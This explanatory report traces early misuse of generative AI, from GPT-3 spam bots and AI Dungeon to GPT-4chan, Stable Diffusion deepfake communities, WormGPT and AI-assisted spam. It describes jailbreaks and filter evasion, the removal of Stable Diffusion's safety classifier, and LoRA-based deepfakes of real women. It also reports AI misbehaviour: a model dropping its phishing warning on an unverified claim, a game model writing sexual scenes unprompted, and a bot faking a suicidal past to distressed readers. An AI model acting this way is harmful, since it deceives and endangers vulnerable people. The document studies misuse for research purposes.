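From June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a hosted model, at first to selected developers. It reviewed what they planned to build and limited how much text they could request. Hosting the model let OpenAI observe for the first time how people used one of its language models, instead of relying on what outsiders wrote about that use.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that over nearly two years the company had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than influence operations. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these purposes, and had anticipated others but not expected them to be so common. Two examples were spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, both of which had featured less prominently than influence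 operations in its risk assessments.

OpenAI kept finding people selling quack remedies, even though it had designed its rules and detection systems around political content and, for its programming model Codex, around malware. This makes the finding more persuasive, because it probably reflects what users were doing rather than what OpenAI was looking for.

But the account doesn't break down the hundreds, so spammers may have been most of them or a small minority. It also gives no dates, so nobody can calculate a lag for the first medical spammer. And the people who applied for GPT-3 accounts were not a representative sample of everyone who might misuse a language model. A state agency had good reason not to send its drafts to an American company that kept records, when it could run GPT-2 or a later open-weight model on its own machines. Spammers are also easier to notice, because they send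 so many requests.

The racist role-play also does not fit the definition of misuse well. Someone who writes racist fantasies with a chatbot and shows them to no one has broken the provider's rules, but it is hard to identify anyone harmed.

### Why limits on length did little

OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because it feared propaganda. In the influence operations that it knew about, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so it assumed that long text was the danger. It then ran a pilot study of longer text with a small number of customers and found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules.

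The likely explanation is that most misuse involves short text. An advertisement for a fake cure, an insult, a forum comment or one turn in a role-playing game takes only a few sentences, so a cap on length doesn't affect it. Such messages become a nuisance when there are many of them, which a limit on the number of requests addresses.

OpenAI had designed its safeguards with a writer of fake news articles in mind. It later came to believe that, even for propaganda, the greater risk could be short posts that amplify misleading material or draw attention to it, though it offered no measurements to support this. The change still shows how a guess about who will misuse a model can shape its safeguards.

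### Borrowed access, and a bot on Reddit

OpenAI vetted its customers, but some of the first people to cause public trouble with GPT-3 were not customers. Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, got help from a doctoral student who already had access. In the summer of 2020, Porr published a blog post that GPT-3 had written from his headline and introduction, with very little editing. It drew more than 26,000 visitors, and one of them wrote to ask whether a machine had written it. Porr later told his readers that he had deceived them. The harm is hard to find, so this is at most a borderline case of misuse.

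A Reddit bot is a stronger candidate for GPT-3's first documented misuse. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reported on 7 October that an account named "thegentlemetre" had posed as a person for more than a week, posting about once a minute. It posted on AskReddit, a forum with more than 30 million users. Cuthbertson (2020), in *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*, adds that it also posted on AskScience and that some of its posts received hundreds of upvotes.

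Philip Winston, a writer, found the bot's pace suspicious and thought its style resembled GPT-3's. Another user traced it to Philosopher AI, an app built on GPT-3 that answered users' questions. One of the bot's comments contained the label "Phil. AI:", which a human checker would have caught. The app's developer, Murat Ayfer, confirmed the source and blocked the bot, which had apparently been drawing its posts from his app automatically. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that all AI products need systems to prevent abuse.

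Many of the posts were harmless, including a popular story about a colony of people who lived in elevator shafts. Others promoted conspiracy theories. When someone asked formerly suicidal users what had helped them, the bot invented a history of suicidal thoughts and credited its parents, teachers and friends. People in distress were taking comfort and advice from that answer, which had 157 upvotes and several heartfelt replies when The Next Web wrote about it.

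Posting once a minute without a break, the bot would have made about 10,000 posts in a week. The Next Web found hundreds still on the site, so either the bot worked in bursts or moderators had removed most of its output. It still posted faster than a person could by hand, so it also counts as misuse at scale. It appeared less than four months after GPT-3 first became available. Nobody publicly established who ran it or why. The best guess is a lone hobbyist, because the bot sold nothing and pushed no consistent political line.

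### AI Dungeon

The longest-running case involved a paying customer that OpenAI had promoted in its marketing. Latitude, a Utah startup, launched the text adventure game AI Dungeon in December 2019. Players typed what their characters did or said, and a language model wrote what happened next. The game first ran on the freely available GPT-2 and attracted 100,000 players in its first month. It added GPT-3 in July 2020.

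Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that in April 2021 a new OpenAI monitoring system found players prompting the game to write sexual scenes that involved children. In DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, later described the discovery as a crisis. According to Utah Business, Latitude began testing a filter on 26 April without telling its players. Many were furious. The filter flagged innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and Latitude planned to have staff read flagged stories that players had thought were private.

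Wired reports that the unwanted sexual content in Latitude's game began before GPT-3 and that players did not always start it. The AI Incident Database, however, files the case under the heading that players "manipulated" a GPT-3 game. Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton acknowledged the content within days of the 2019 launch, and players noticed in the early months that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Some players complained that the game introduced sexual themes unprompted, and Adler recalls that sometimes the users initiated the scenes and sometimes the AI did.

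If the model started the scene, that was a model error, not misuse. When a player deliberately asked for such a scene, OpenAI and Latitude both treated it as abuse, and Latitude had already banned players for it. People dispute whether private fiction of this kind harms anyone else, so this is a borderline case under the definition used here. If it counts, players were misusing GPT-2 within months of its full release, and OpenAI's forum monitoring had not detected them.

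A player who had found a security flaw downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April. He analysed 188,000 of them and found that 31% contained words suggesting explicit sexual content. This widely repeated figure is easy to misread because it covers sexual stories of every kind and does not show how many involved children. Most of the stories it counts may well have been adult material that Latitude permitted.

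It is also unclear whether the players had broken a rule. Utah Business writes that the content violated OpenAI's terms of service. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude's own account, says that OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit such material after the discovery, then gave Latitude very little time to build filters or adopt OpenAI's stricter ones. OpenAI's 2022 account fits Latitude's version better, since in it OpenAI admits that it was slow to act on some misuse for which it had no clear policy.

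OpenAI had also required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but Wired found that it had exempted Latitude. So a known customer with more than 20,000 players a day had some of the least restricted access to GPT-3. OpenAI had mainly vetted the companies that applied for access, but the trouble came from their users.

### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, working alone, built GPT-4chan, the kind of automated hate-posting machine that people had worried about since GPT-2. He started with GPT-J, an open-weight model that the volunteer group EleutherAI had released the year before, and fine-tuned it on more than three million discussion threads from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, where racist and antisemitic posts are routine.

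Kilcher then used the model to run bots on the same board. The Gradient (2022) reports that they wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. The posts appeared to come from the Seychelles, and other users grew suspicious of a single poster from there who appeared in every thread. According to Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, users had to work out whether the posts came from bots or from federal government infiltrators, whose presence they constantly suspect. After they identified the bots, Kilcher adjusted them and sent them back.

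He revealed the project in a video on 3 June 2022 and released the trained model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He told The Verge (*YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile*, 2022) that it was a "prank" with little harmful effect, since people on that board expect both bots and foul language. He replied to critics elsewhere that nobody could name a concrete harm from GPT-4chan, or even a likely one that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple text-matching rule could not also cause. He had withheld the bots' code, which he considered the hard part.

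This is again an argument from marginal risk, and it is somewhat persuasive about the posts, since another 30,000 hateful messages on a board full of them probably changed few minds. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, disagreed, writing that teenagers use the site heavily and that no ethics board would have approved exposing them to such material without their knowledge.

The argument is much weaker when applied to the downloadable model. GPT-J could already produce hate speech, but a would-be harasser first had to find the data and train the model, and the project took Kilcher about three months. The Gradient also rejects his demand for evidence of harm, comparing it to publishing a malware kit and calling it safe a few days later because no attack has come to light. The 2019 forum search had the same weakness, since a lack of known misuse doesn't show that a model is safe.

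Kilcher does not fit the 2019 tiers very well. He had the skills of the middle tier or better and the motives of the bottom one. The video became his fifth most watched, with 143,000 views, though he did not run advertisements on it. A ranking by skill puts him among the builders of malicious products, who are presumably after money, but he seems to have wanted an audience.

Hugging Face first restricted access to the model, using a feature its engineers rushed out for the purpose, and then removed it. Kilcher had contacted the company before he published, but the restriction did not exist yet. Fortune (2022) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have tried to discourage it. By early July, 360 people, most of them AI researchers, had signed a statement condemning what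 Kilcher had done. People downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face removed it, and by then several people had posted copies elsewhere.

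## Stable Diffusion and the communities around open image models, 2022 to 2026

Stable Diffusion leaked to 4chan users about eleven weeks after Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan. The London company Stability AI had developed the model with researchers at a Munich university and the software firm Runway. It generates images from written descriptions and was small enough to run on a home computer.

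Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. During training, the computer adds random noise to captioned pictures and the network learns to remove it. To draw something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's text. The training pictures came from the web, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* points out that a substantial number were pornographic. The model therefore also learned to draw naked bodies.

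OpenAI had shown what such a model could do in April 2022 with DALL-E 2, which it kept on its own computers. It blocked prompts with explicit words or famous names and suspended users who kept trying. *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, by Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, describes Reddit users who tried to get pornography out of DALL-E 2 with prompts worded to evade the filters, and who often lost their accounts. The three researchers knew of no clear success. So by August some people had been looking for a way round the filters for months.

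### Two weeks in August 2022

- 10 August: Stability AI offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, a date given in Know Your Meme's *Stable Diffusion*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, more than 10,000 beta testers were by then making 1.7 million images a day.
- 17 August: the AI Incident Database gives this date for the leak to 4chan and the celebrity pornography that followed.
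- 22 August: Stability AI published the weights for everyone.
- 24 August: the OECD monitor's entry on fake celebrity nudes has this date. It also covers Reddit's bans on several forums that shared them.

The second date is the least certain. The database gives a single date for the leak and the pornography, but the pornography may have come a day or more later. Casper and his co-authors say only that the weights leaked "a few days" before 22 August. Solaiman counts 12 days between the start of hosted access and the leak. That cannot be right if hosted access started on 10 August, because the leak would then fall on 22 August, the day of the public release. She may have counted from the beta test, which had begun earlier.

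The first documented misusers of Stable Diffusion were members of an online community, whether the lag is measured from the leak or from the official release. If the weights leaked on 17 August and the nudes were in the news by 24 August, the misuse began at most a week after the leak and perhaps within hours. Relative to the official release, it began between five days before and two days after. The 10,000 beta testers had the model before 4chan did, and some of them may have misused it first, but there is no dated record of that.

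Reddit banned at least three forums for AI-made pornography under its rule against intimate images shared without consent. It apparently acted within days, whereas it had taken more than three months to close the face-swapping forum in 2018. The bans did little to limit use of the model, since anyone could now download it.

### What Stability AI expected of its users

Neither of Stability AI's two release posts names anyone who might misuse the model. The second, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, says the company had worked hard on a "safe and ethical release" and describes two safeguards.

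Stability AI's release post for Stable Diffusion described two safeguards. The first was a licence that made ethical and legal use "your responsibility" and had to accompany every copy. A licence can restrain a business that might be sued, but it has little effect on an anonymous forum user whom the company can't identify. The second was a safety classifier, a program that checks each finished picture and removes those that "may not be desired by the model user". That description treats the user as the person who needs protection, but someone who asks for a fake nude wants the output. Users could also readily adjust the classifier's settings, according to the post.

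They could also remove it altogether, as the columnist Parmy Olson noted in the Taipei Times (2022) after interviewing Emad Mostaque, the company's founder and chief executive. Mostaque expected 99 percent of users to have good intentions. Even if he was right, the remaining 1 percent would have been 100 of the beta testers, who would have made 17,000 images a day at the average of 170 each.

Mostaque also told Olson that more fake images were coming anyway, and that people would adapt by assuming any surprising picture was "probably just created". This is a reasonable reply to worries about forged news photographs, because a forgery loses its power once nobody believes it. It does not work for sexual images, because a fake nude can humiliate a woman even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake, and the men on 4chan were not trying to fool anyone.

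Mostaque said that several thousand developers and supporters had discussed on Discord when it would be safe to release the model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* found no public report that Stability AI had tested how easily the model would produce sexual images of real people.

Casper and colleagues blamed OpenAI too. Its long report on DALL-E 2's risks had barely mentioned that other developers might copy the model, though others had already copied GPT-3. OpenAI had guarded against its own customers, and the misuse came through another company's product. (Casper also co-wrote *Video Deepfake Abuse*, so the two critiques are not independent.)

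### The filtered version

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, after removing adult pictures from the training data. Comparing it with version 1 gives a rough test of whether filtering works. *Video Deepfake Abuse* compared the two on Civitai, a website where people share images and altered versions of image models. Searches for sexual images made with version 1 returned more than 179,000 results, against 128 for version 2. Users had posted 37,075 altered models tagged as sexual that were based on version 1, and 186 based on version 2.

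Most of this very large drop in sexual models reflects people abandoning version 2 for every purpose. Version 1 had 0.49 sexual models for each ordinary altered model, and version 2 had 0.20. These ratios imply that the number of ordinary models also fell, from about 76,000 to about 900. Some users wrote that the community had dropped version 2 because it couldn't draw nudes, while others complained that it was also poor at drawing celebrities and imitating artists.

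Stability AI released its next major model, SDXL, in July 2023. Its technical report gave no details about sexual material in the training data, and the ratio on Civitai rose to 0.69. *Video Deepfake Abuse* infers that the company had resumed training on such material after the backlash. If so, hobbyists who had paid nothing for the previous model influenced how the company built SDXL.

### A model of one person

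The first fakes made with Stable Diffusion mostly showed celebrities, because the training data contained many captioned pictures of film stars and hardly any of a particular classmate or colleague. This lack of pictures protected private individuals for about a month. In September 2022 researchers released DreamBooth, a method of fine-tuning an image model on three to five pictures of a subject so that it could draw that subject in any scene the user described.

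A cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, later became the usual one. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of them and produces a new model as big as the old one. LoRA leaves the original table *W* alone and learns a small correction to it, which is the product of two thin tables *B* and *A*:

W′ = W + BA

If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If *B* is 1,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 1,000, together they hold 16,000, or 1.6% as many. Training adjusts far fewer numbers, so a home computer can do it, and the result is a small add-on file.

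*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that people can share these files separately from the model they modify. This matters more than the saving in computing power because one person can gather photographs of a woman and train the file, and thousands of others can then make pictures of her without having any photographs themselves. Most such files are harmless and teach a model an art style or a cartoon character. But a file that contains a real woman's likeness can be used for as long as anyone keeps a copy, and she may never learn that it exists.

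### Counting the models

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the models on the public site Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", a tag that almost always meant a model for making photorealistic pictures of a real person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Four in five were LoRA files. The earliest dated from November 2022, the month Civitai launched and three months after the release of Stable Diffusion.

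Not all of the people labeled celebrities were well known. More than 1,000 of the models had tags linking the subject to Instagram, and one woman had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

A fairly small group uploaded most of the models. Of the 2,804 accounts that uploaded any, about half had uploaded only one model, while a single account had uploaded 975.

Hawkins and colleagues took a second sample from Civitai and Hugging Face by searching for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in the name. Flux is an open-weight image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They dropped models with few downloads and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. They classed a model as a deepfake model if its name or description pointed to an identifiable person, including through a role an actor had played. Just over 2,000 qualified, and 96% of those were of women. On Civitai,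 people had downloaded the models of women about 1.46 million times and the models of men about 24,000 times, a ratio of 60 to one.

Deepfake models made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion sample and 29% of the Flux sample. The share was 44% among Flux add-ons uploaded to Civitai in December 2024, four months after Flux came out. Hawkins and colleagues think the newer model made fine-tuning easier and the results better. The existing community may also have contributed, since by 2024 it had tutorials, an audience and a place to post, none of which existed for Stable Diffusion in August 2022.

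The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they counted models that could make fakes rather than the fakes themselves. Some people who download a model of an actress will make a clothed portrait, or nothing. Only 77 of the 34,439 models had the tag "nude", though 4,998 had the tag "sexy". Uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, because Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people from its pages but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so a model with non-suggestive sample images could stay up. One uploader noted in the description that the training pictures had been explicit. The lopsided choice of subjects is hard to explain without a sexual motive, but the share of the 14.9 million downloads that led to abuse is unknown.

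### Six dollars a request

In October 2023 Civitai began letting users post "bounties", paid requests for a picture or a model. For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer collected the 4,847 bounties that were public by the end of January 2025. Most were for LoRA files, so buyers wanted a reusable tool more often than a finished image.

The researchers sorted the requests using Civitai's own ratings of the sample pictures attached to each one, then had a language model assign a theme to the requests that looked innocent. A person checked every request that the language model marked as a deepfake and confirmed 323 requests for images or models of real people. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men, roughly the same imbalance that Hawkins and colleagues found among the available models.

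Sexual requests of all kinds made up 48% of the total, and most involved no identifiable person. Their weekly share rose steadily and passed 50% by September 2024.

Only 24 of the 323 deepfake requests were openly sexual, but that is probably an undercount. The language model would not process explicit pictures, so Ghosh and colleagues gave it only the title and description of requests that included them. It would therefore have missed a request with an explicit picture of a woman whom the buyer did not name. The researchers also note that a supplier may send sexual material to a buyer who did not ask for it.

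Some users objected. When they questioned the ethics of one request, the buyer said the woman in the pictures was his wife. Nobody could verify this, and the site gave her no way to confirm it.

Civitai's founder saw the hobbyists as a community rather than a market. He told the journalist Sharon Goldman, in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*, that they were "an open source community of hobbyists" who had perhaps pushed the technology further than Stability AI had. The sums involved support his view. Sexual bounties paid $6.00 on average and the others $5.30, and all bounties together totaled about $27,000 over more than 15 months. Tips for the celebrity models came to roughly $1,500, or about 50 cents per uploader. Buyers also made private payments that left no record, but it seems unlikely that many people were earning a living from this.

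Still, the bounties created a market even at six dollars, because they let a stranger choose the target and set a price instead of leaving the choice to the hobbyist. The company running it was a business, with more than $5 million in venture capital and at least 12 million visitors a month by late 2024. It was probably a commercial operator whose suppliers were still mostly hobbyists. The bounties began 14 months after the release of Stable Diffusion, whereas misuse by the 4chan community began within a few days.

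### Removing the files

Civitai banned bounties for content depicting real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. In May 2025 it extended the ban to models depicting real people. The Oxford Internet Institute, where Hawkins and his co-authors worked, welcomed the decision in a press notice, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, and said that all 35,000 models in their study would be removed. *Video Deepfake Abuse* attributes the ban to new regulations and pressure from payment processors.

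Users who had copies of the banned models organised an archive of more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them again to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. On 4chan, Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief spike in posts about such tools in July and August 2025. They suggest that sharing may have moved there from Civitai, though the two-month delay means the spike could have had other causes.

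In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) followed links from a 4chan board to 1,451 models that their makers described as sexual. Nearly all were on a single archive site, which the researchers chose not to name and which was thriving in early 2026. A main hosting site had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them. Of the models built around one named person, 98.6% were of women.

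### From celebrities to acquaintances

Cui and colleagues also collected the board's posts for the 41 days from 27 January to 8 March 2026 and used detection software to pick out 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos. They estimate that 56% showed people who were not celebrities, counting anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity.

They compare this with under 5% in earlier research and conclude that the targets have shifted. Part of the difference comes from where researchers looked. MrDeepFakes, the source of much of the earlier data, allowed only celebrities. Uploaders on Civitai chose subjects whom strangers would want. The 4chan board takes requests, which show whom ordinary users want depicted. Requests for private individuals outnumbered those for celebrities almost three to one. The software that separated private individuals from celebrities correctly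 classified 88 of 100 test images, so the 56% is approximate too.

There has probably been a real change. With LoRA, a man needed perhaps 20 good photographs of a woman, which made actresses easier targets. Newer methods can work from one. The split between models fits this explanation. Among the images whose model Cui and colleagues could identify, SDXL, for which hobbyists had made hundreds of celebrity add-ons, accounted for 36% of those showing celebrities but only 18% of the rest.

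The board works much like Civitai's bounties, except that requesters don't pay. They post a photograph, and the few members with the skill and equipment, whom the others call "wizards", fill the order. One wizard produced 780 items in the 41 days. Some wizards post a menu and house rules. They get attention and standing in return for their work, so a community can take orders without becoming a market.

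### Child sexual abuse imagery

Researchers later found child sexual abuse imagery in the data used to train the first version of Stable Diffusion. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, the American clearing house for child exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These totals also include grooming guides and undressing apps and do not separate open-weight models from hosted ones, so they do not show who first made child sexual abuse imagery with an open-weight model, or when.

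The best description of offenders is of an international online community with hundreds of members. Police made dozens of arrests connected to it in early 2025, about two and a half years after Stable Diffusion appeared, but the timing of the arrests does not show when the first offence took place.

Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for this purpose, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for photorealistic images of minors. So the site could enforce a rule when it chose to. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such imagery, reported a 26,362% rise in photorealistic AI videos of child abuse between 2024 and 2025. A rise that large must have started from a very small number, which shows how recent the move to video is.

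### Wan 2.1 and open video models

The Chinese company Alibaba released Wan 2.1, an open-weight video model, in early 2025. It can animate a single photograph, so users can put a particular woman in a clip without training an add-on.

Alibaba seems to have learned something from the history of image models, since its technical report says, in one sentence, that the company scored all its training data for sexual content and filtered out what was inappropriate. The report does not mention a staged release or testing for sexual output, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* found nothing in the licence about sexual images made without consent.

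The community used Wan despite the filter. In autumn 2025, *Video Deepfake Abuse* searched Reddit for the names of the ten video models it was comparing. Wan accounted for 16% of the results in three ordinary forums and 40% in three sexual ones. Among altered video models on Civitai and an archive of it, Wan accounted for 41% of the ordinary ones and 62% of the sexual ones. Its share of finished videos on Civitai hardly differed between the two categories, because people there used Wan for nearly everything. Wan's overall popularity therefore explains part of its use in pornography, but not the gap between ordinary and sexual forums on Reddit.

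Those searches counted sexual material of every kind, including videos of people who don't exist. The evidence about real people comes from 4chan, where Cui and colleagues traced 66.5% of the videos in early 2026 to Wan. The next most common model, Tencent's HunyuanVideo, accounted for 7.3%. Private individuals appeared in 60% of all the videos, a higher share than in the still images. Detection software attributed each clip to a model from five frames, so the exact shares are uncertain, but Wan's lead is too large for that to matter much.

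The same kind of community therefore adopted the leading open video model and adapted it in the same way. The speed is harder to compare because neither study dates the first abusive video made with Wan. The 4chan sample begins about 11 months after the release, which sets only a loose upper limit on the time between release and misuse. Wan could animate a photograph of a private person from the day it came out, whereas Stable Diffusion's early misusers in 2022 began with celebrities and needed new methods before they could easily target anyone else.

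## Spammers and cybercriminals after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

Most of the people who made fakes with open image models worked for attention or a few dollars. Professional criminals have a stronger reason to try new tools, and many security analysts expected them to be among the first to misuse ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. This was a reasonable expectation, because criminals don't need a legal department's approval to try new software, they keep whatever they earn with it, and its mistakes usually harm strangers instead of them. ChatGPT was also free, wrote fluent English for people who couldn't, and produced working code on request.

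On 6 January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) described members of underground forums showing off programs they had written with it in December. Later that month, the security company Recorded Future's threat assessment, *I, Chatbot* (2023), rated cybercriminals a more immediate danger than states, whereas OpenAI had put states first when it assessed GPT-2. By the summer, sellers were advertising chatbots made for crime.

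### Three forum posts in December 2022

The January report rested mainly on three posts. On 21 December a forum member called USDoD posted a program for encrypting files, said it was the first he had written, and confirmed that OpenAI's software had helped him finish it. On 29 December another member shared a simple program that gathered documents from a computer and sent them elsewhere. On 31 December someone explained how to build a black-market website with ChatGPT, though the code he published only looked up cryptocurrency prices.

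The posts prove that people on criminal forums were trying ChatGPT within three weeks of its release, but not that anyone had robbed or attacked a victim with it. USDoD's program had harmless uses, and Check Point Research thought its errors needed fixing before it could serve as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. USDoD already sold stolen databases and access to hacked companies, so his business did not depend on writing code. The member who shared the document-stealing program was also experienced, and seemed to be offering it as an example for less skilled members to copy.

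Sharing a data-stealing program on a criminal forum risks harm to others, so it counts as misuse under the definition used here. The lag for criminals was therefore at most 29 days, or 21 if USDoD's program also counts. For 4chan users with Stable Diffusion, the lag was at most a week.

In other threads from early 2023, which attracted less press attention, forum members explained how to sell AI-generated pictures on Etsy or short e-books written by ChatGPT online. Check Point Research classed these schemes as fraud, which is debatable, but they were a better guide than the malware to what forum members would do over the next three years.

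### WormGPT and its imitators

In July 2023 the security startup SlashNext warned that criminals were using a chatbot called WormGPT to write persuasive emails for defrauding businesses, as SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom 'WormGPT' for business email compromise attacks* (2023) reported. WormGPT had none of ChatGPT's restrictions. According to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, WormGPT's maker launched it in June after training GPT-J, the open-weight model behind GPT-4chan, on malware, phishing templates and fraudulent business emails. He charged between $70 and $5,600, depending on the version.

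WormGPT's maker was a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. In Krebs on Security's *Meet the Brains Behind the Malware-Friendly AI Chat Service 'WormGPT'* (2023), he said that roughly 200 customers had paid and that he was not running the service for money. He was already adding restrictions because customers kept trying to use it for ransomware and phishing. The project soon announced it was closing because of media pressure.

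In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) traced $28,325 in payments made between 20 July and 12 September 2023 to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. This was very little for a product that had alarmed the security industry, though it was good money for a recent graduate. Some of it came from people who received nothing. The researchers paid for WormGPT and two rivals, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT, and never got access to any of them.

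Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering the period from ChatGPT's release to October 2023. Only 25 advertised malicious chatbots. These came from 11 sellers and offered 14 services, the earliest on 12 April 2023. The study's total of 212 malicious chatbots also includes 198 free ones on Poe and FlowGPT, where anyone can set up a chatbot on top of an existing model. The researchers included a free chatbot if a filter flagged its description as unsuitable and it gave at least one usable answer when asked for malware, a phishing email or a scam website. A chatbot built for unrestricted role-play could meet that test. The 212 is a reasonable count of chatbots that would have helped a criminal, but it is little evidence of how many criminals used them.

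Most of the paid products were not new models either. When the security company TrendAI reviewed the market in spring 2024, in *Back to the Hype*, WormGPT was still the only one that looked like a model trained on criminal material. The others were mostly scams or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. BlackhatGPT's sellers presented it in demonstration videos as an original model, but it just passed requests to OpenAI with a jailbreak attached. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* found users on four criminal forums accusing WormGPT's imitators of being scams and calling ChatGPT overrated. Sellers later reused the WormGPT name for products that ran on the mainstream models Grok and Mixtral, according to Information Security Buzz.

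### Content farms, AkiraBot and bulk mail

Spammers used language models on a far larger scale than malware developers did. OpenAI had already found spammers among GPT-3's users, and mediocre text is immediately useful for spam.

Content farms, which publish masses of cheap articles to earn advertising money, were among the first to misuse the new models visibly. On 1 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the website-rating company NewsGuard reported 49 sites in seven languages that seemed to be wholly or mostly AI-written. By May 2025 its count was 1,271. Each of the original 49 had published at least one article containing a chatbot's error message, so the method missed publishers who removed those messages. Some of the later growth also reflects two more years of searching. An AI-written article is not necessarily misuse, since it can be accurate and harmless.

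AkiraBot is a clearer case. It is a program that fills contact forms and customer-service chats on small businesses' websites with advertisements for a search-ranking service. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO Spam* reports that the service costs about $30 a month and calls it a scam. SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot*, based on copies of the program and its logs, found that the program had targeted more than 420,000 website domains and successfully spammed at least 80,000 since September 2024.

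AkiraBot sent text from each target's website to GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, which wrote a message mentioning what the business did. Because every message was different, a filter could no longer block them all by recognising one text. OpenAI had released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, and the operator probably began using it about two months later. The operator was not new to spam, as SentinelLABS found a message from 2023 that matched one of the program's fixed templates. Much of the engineering went into getting past tests meant to keep bots out, and the language model improved one step of a business that already worked. OpenAI disabled the operator's access key after SentinelLABS reported it.

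In 2026 Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, recovered the AI chat logs of a bulk mailer who relied on AI much more heavily. He had tens of millions of email addresses and wanted to know which still worked, so he sent people a fake privacy-policy update from a website most of them had probably never used. He understood email well but not programming, and used an AI model to do nearly all the work of building and fixing his system. When he asked whether the plan was legal, he got a warning from the model that it was close to phishing. The model withdrew the warning after he claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former users. The system worked poorly. The signatures that prove where an email comes from failed throughout the period the logs cover, and Gmail began to limit his messages.

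### What 97,895 forum threads contained

The most thorough study of what ordinary cybercriminals did with these models is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), led from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. The team searched the centre's archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

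Many of these threads have little to do with AI, since a word like "model" can turn up anywhere. Software sorted them into 122 topics, and the researchers identified 11 of these as being about AI. None of the 11 exceeded 100 threads in any month. These counts are somewhat too low, because the software leaves out any thread that does not fit a topic. In a check on six boards devoted to AI, it had left out 43.7% of the threads. Even twice as many threads would be few for an archive of this size.

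The researchers also read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 600 from random samples, and a language model flagged the other 2,603 as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking. If novices were writing malware with ChatGPT, this selection should have made them easier to find.

Hughes and colleagues found that threads about criminal chatbots consisted largely of requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. Nobody gave a convincing account of a beginner producing a working tool with one of these chatbots. The developers of one much-publicised product admitted in 2024 that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". When someone posted a recipe for hiding malware using the Chinese model DeepSeek, an experienced member replied that such methods would make a security analyst's job very easy. The researchers found no credible report of anyone using a model to discover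 a new security flaw.

People who could already program benefited, mostly by saving time on routine code, and often in their day jobs or hobbies. They knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes. Beginners lacked these skills, and ready-made criminal software served them better anyway.

AI made the most difference to the money-making schemes that had been common on these forums for years. Members mass-produced blogs to attract advertising, ran social media bots and wrote e-books about cryptocurrency. One typical method brought in a few hundred dollars a week and still required a lot of copying, pasting and editing. Other members used generated text, pictures and cloned voices to run romance scams or to sell sexual conversations while posing as someone else.

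Threads about automated article-writing peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues think this may be a sign of success, because people stop asking for advice once a method works. But some members may have given up instead. Hughes and colleagues also report that, from 2024, members complained of falling income from sites that used these articles, as people turned from search engines to chatbots and Google began to show AI summaries above its results.

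### Why most criminals were slow to innovate

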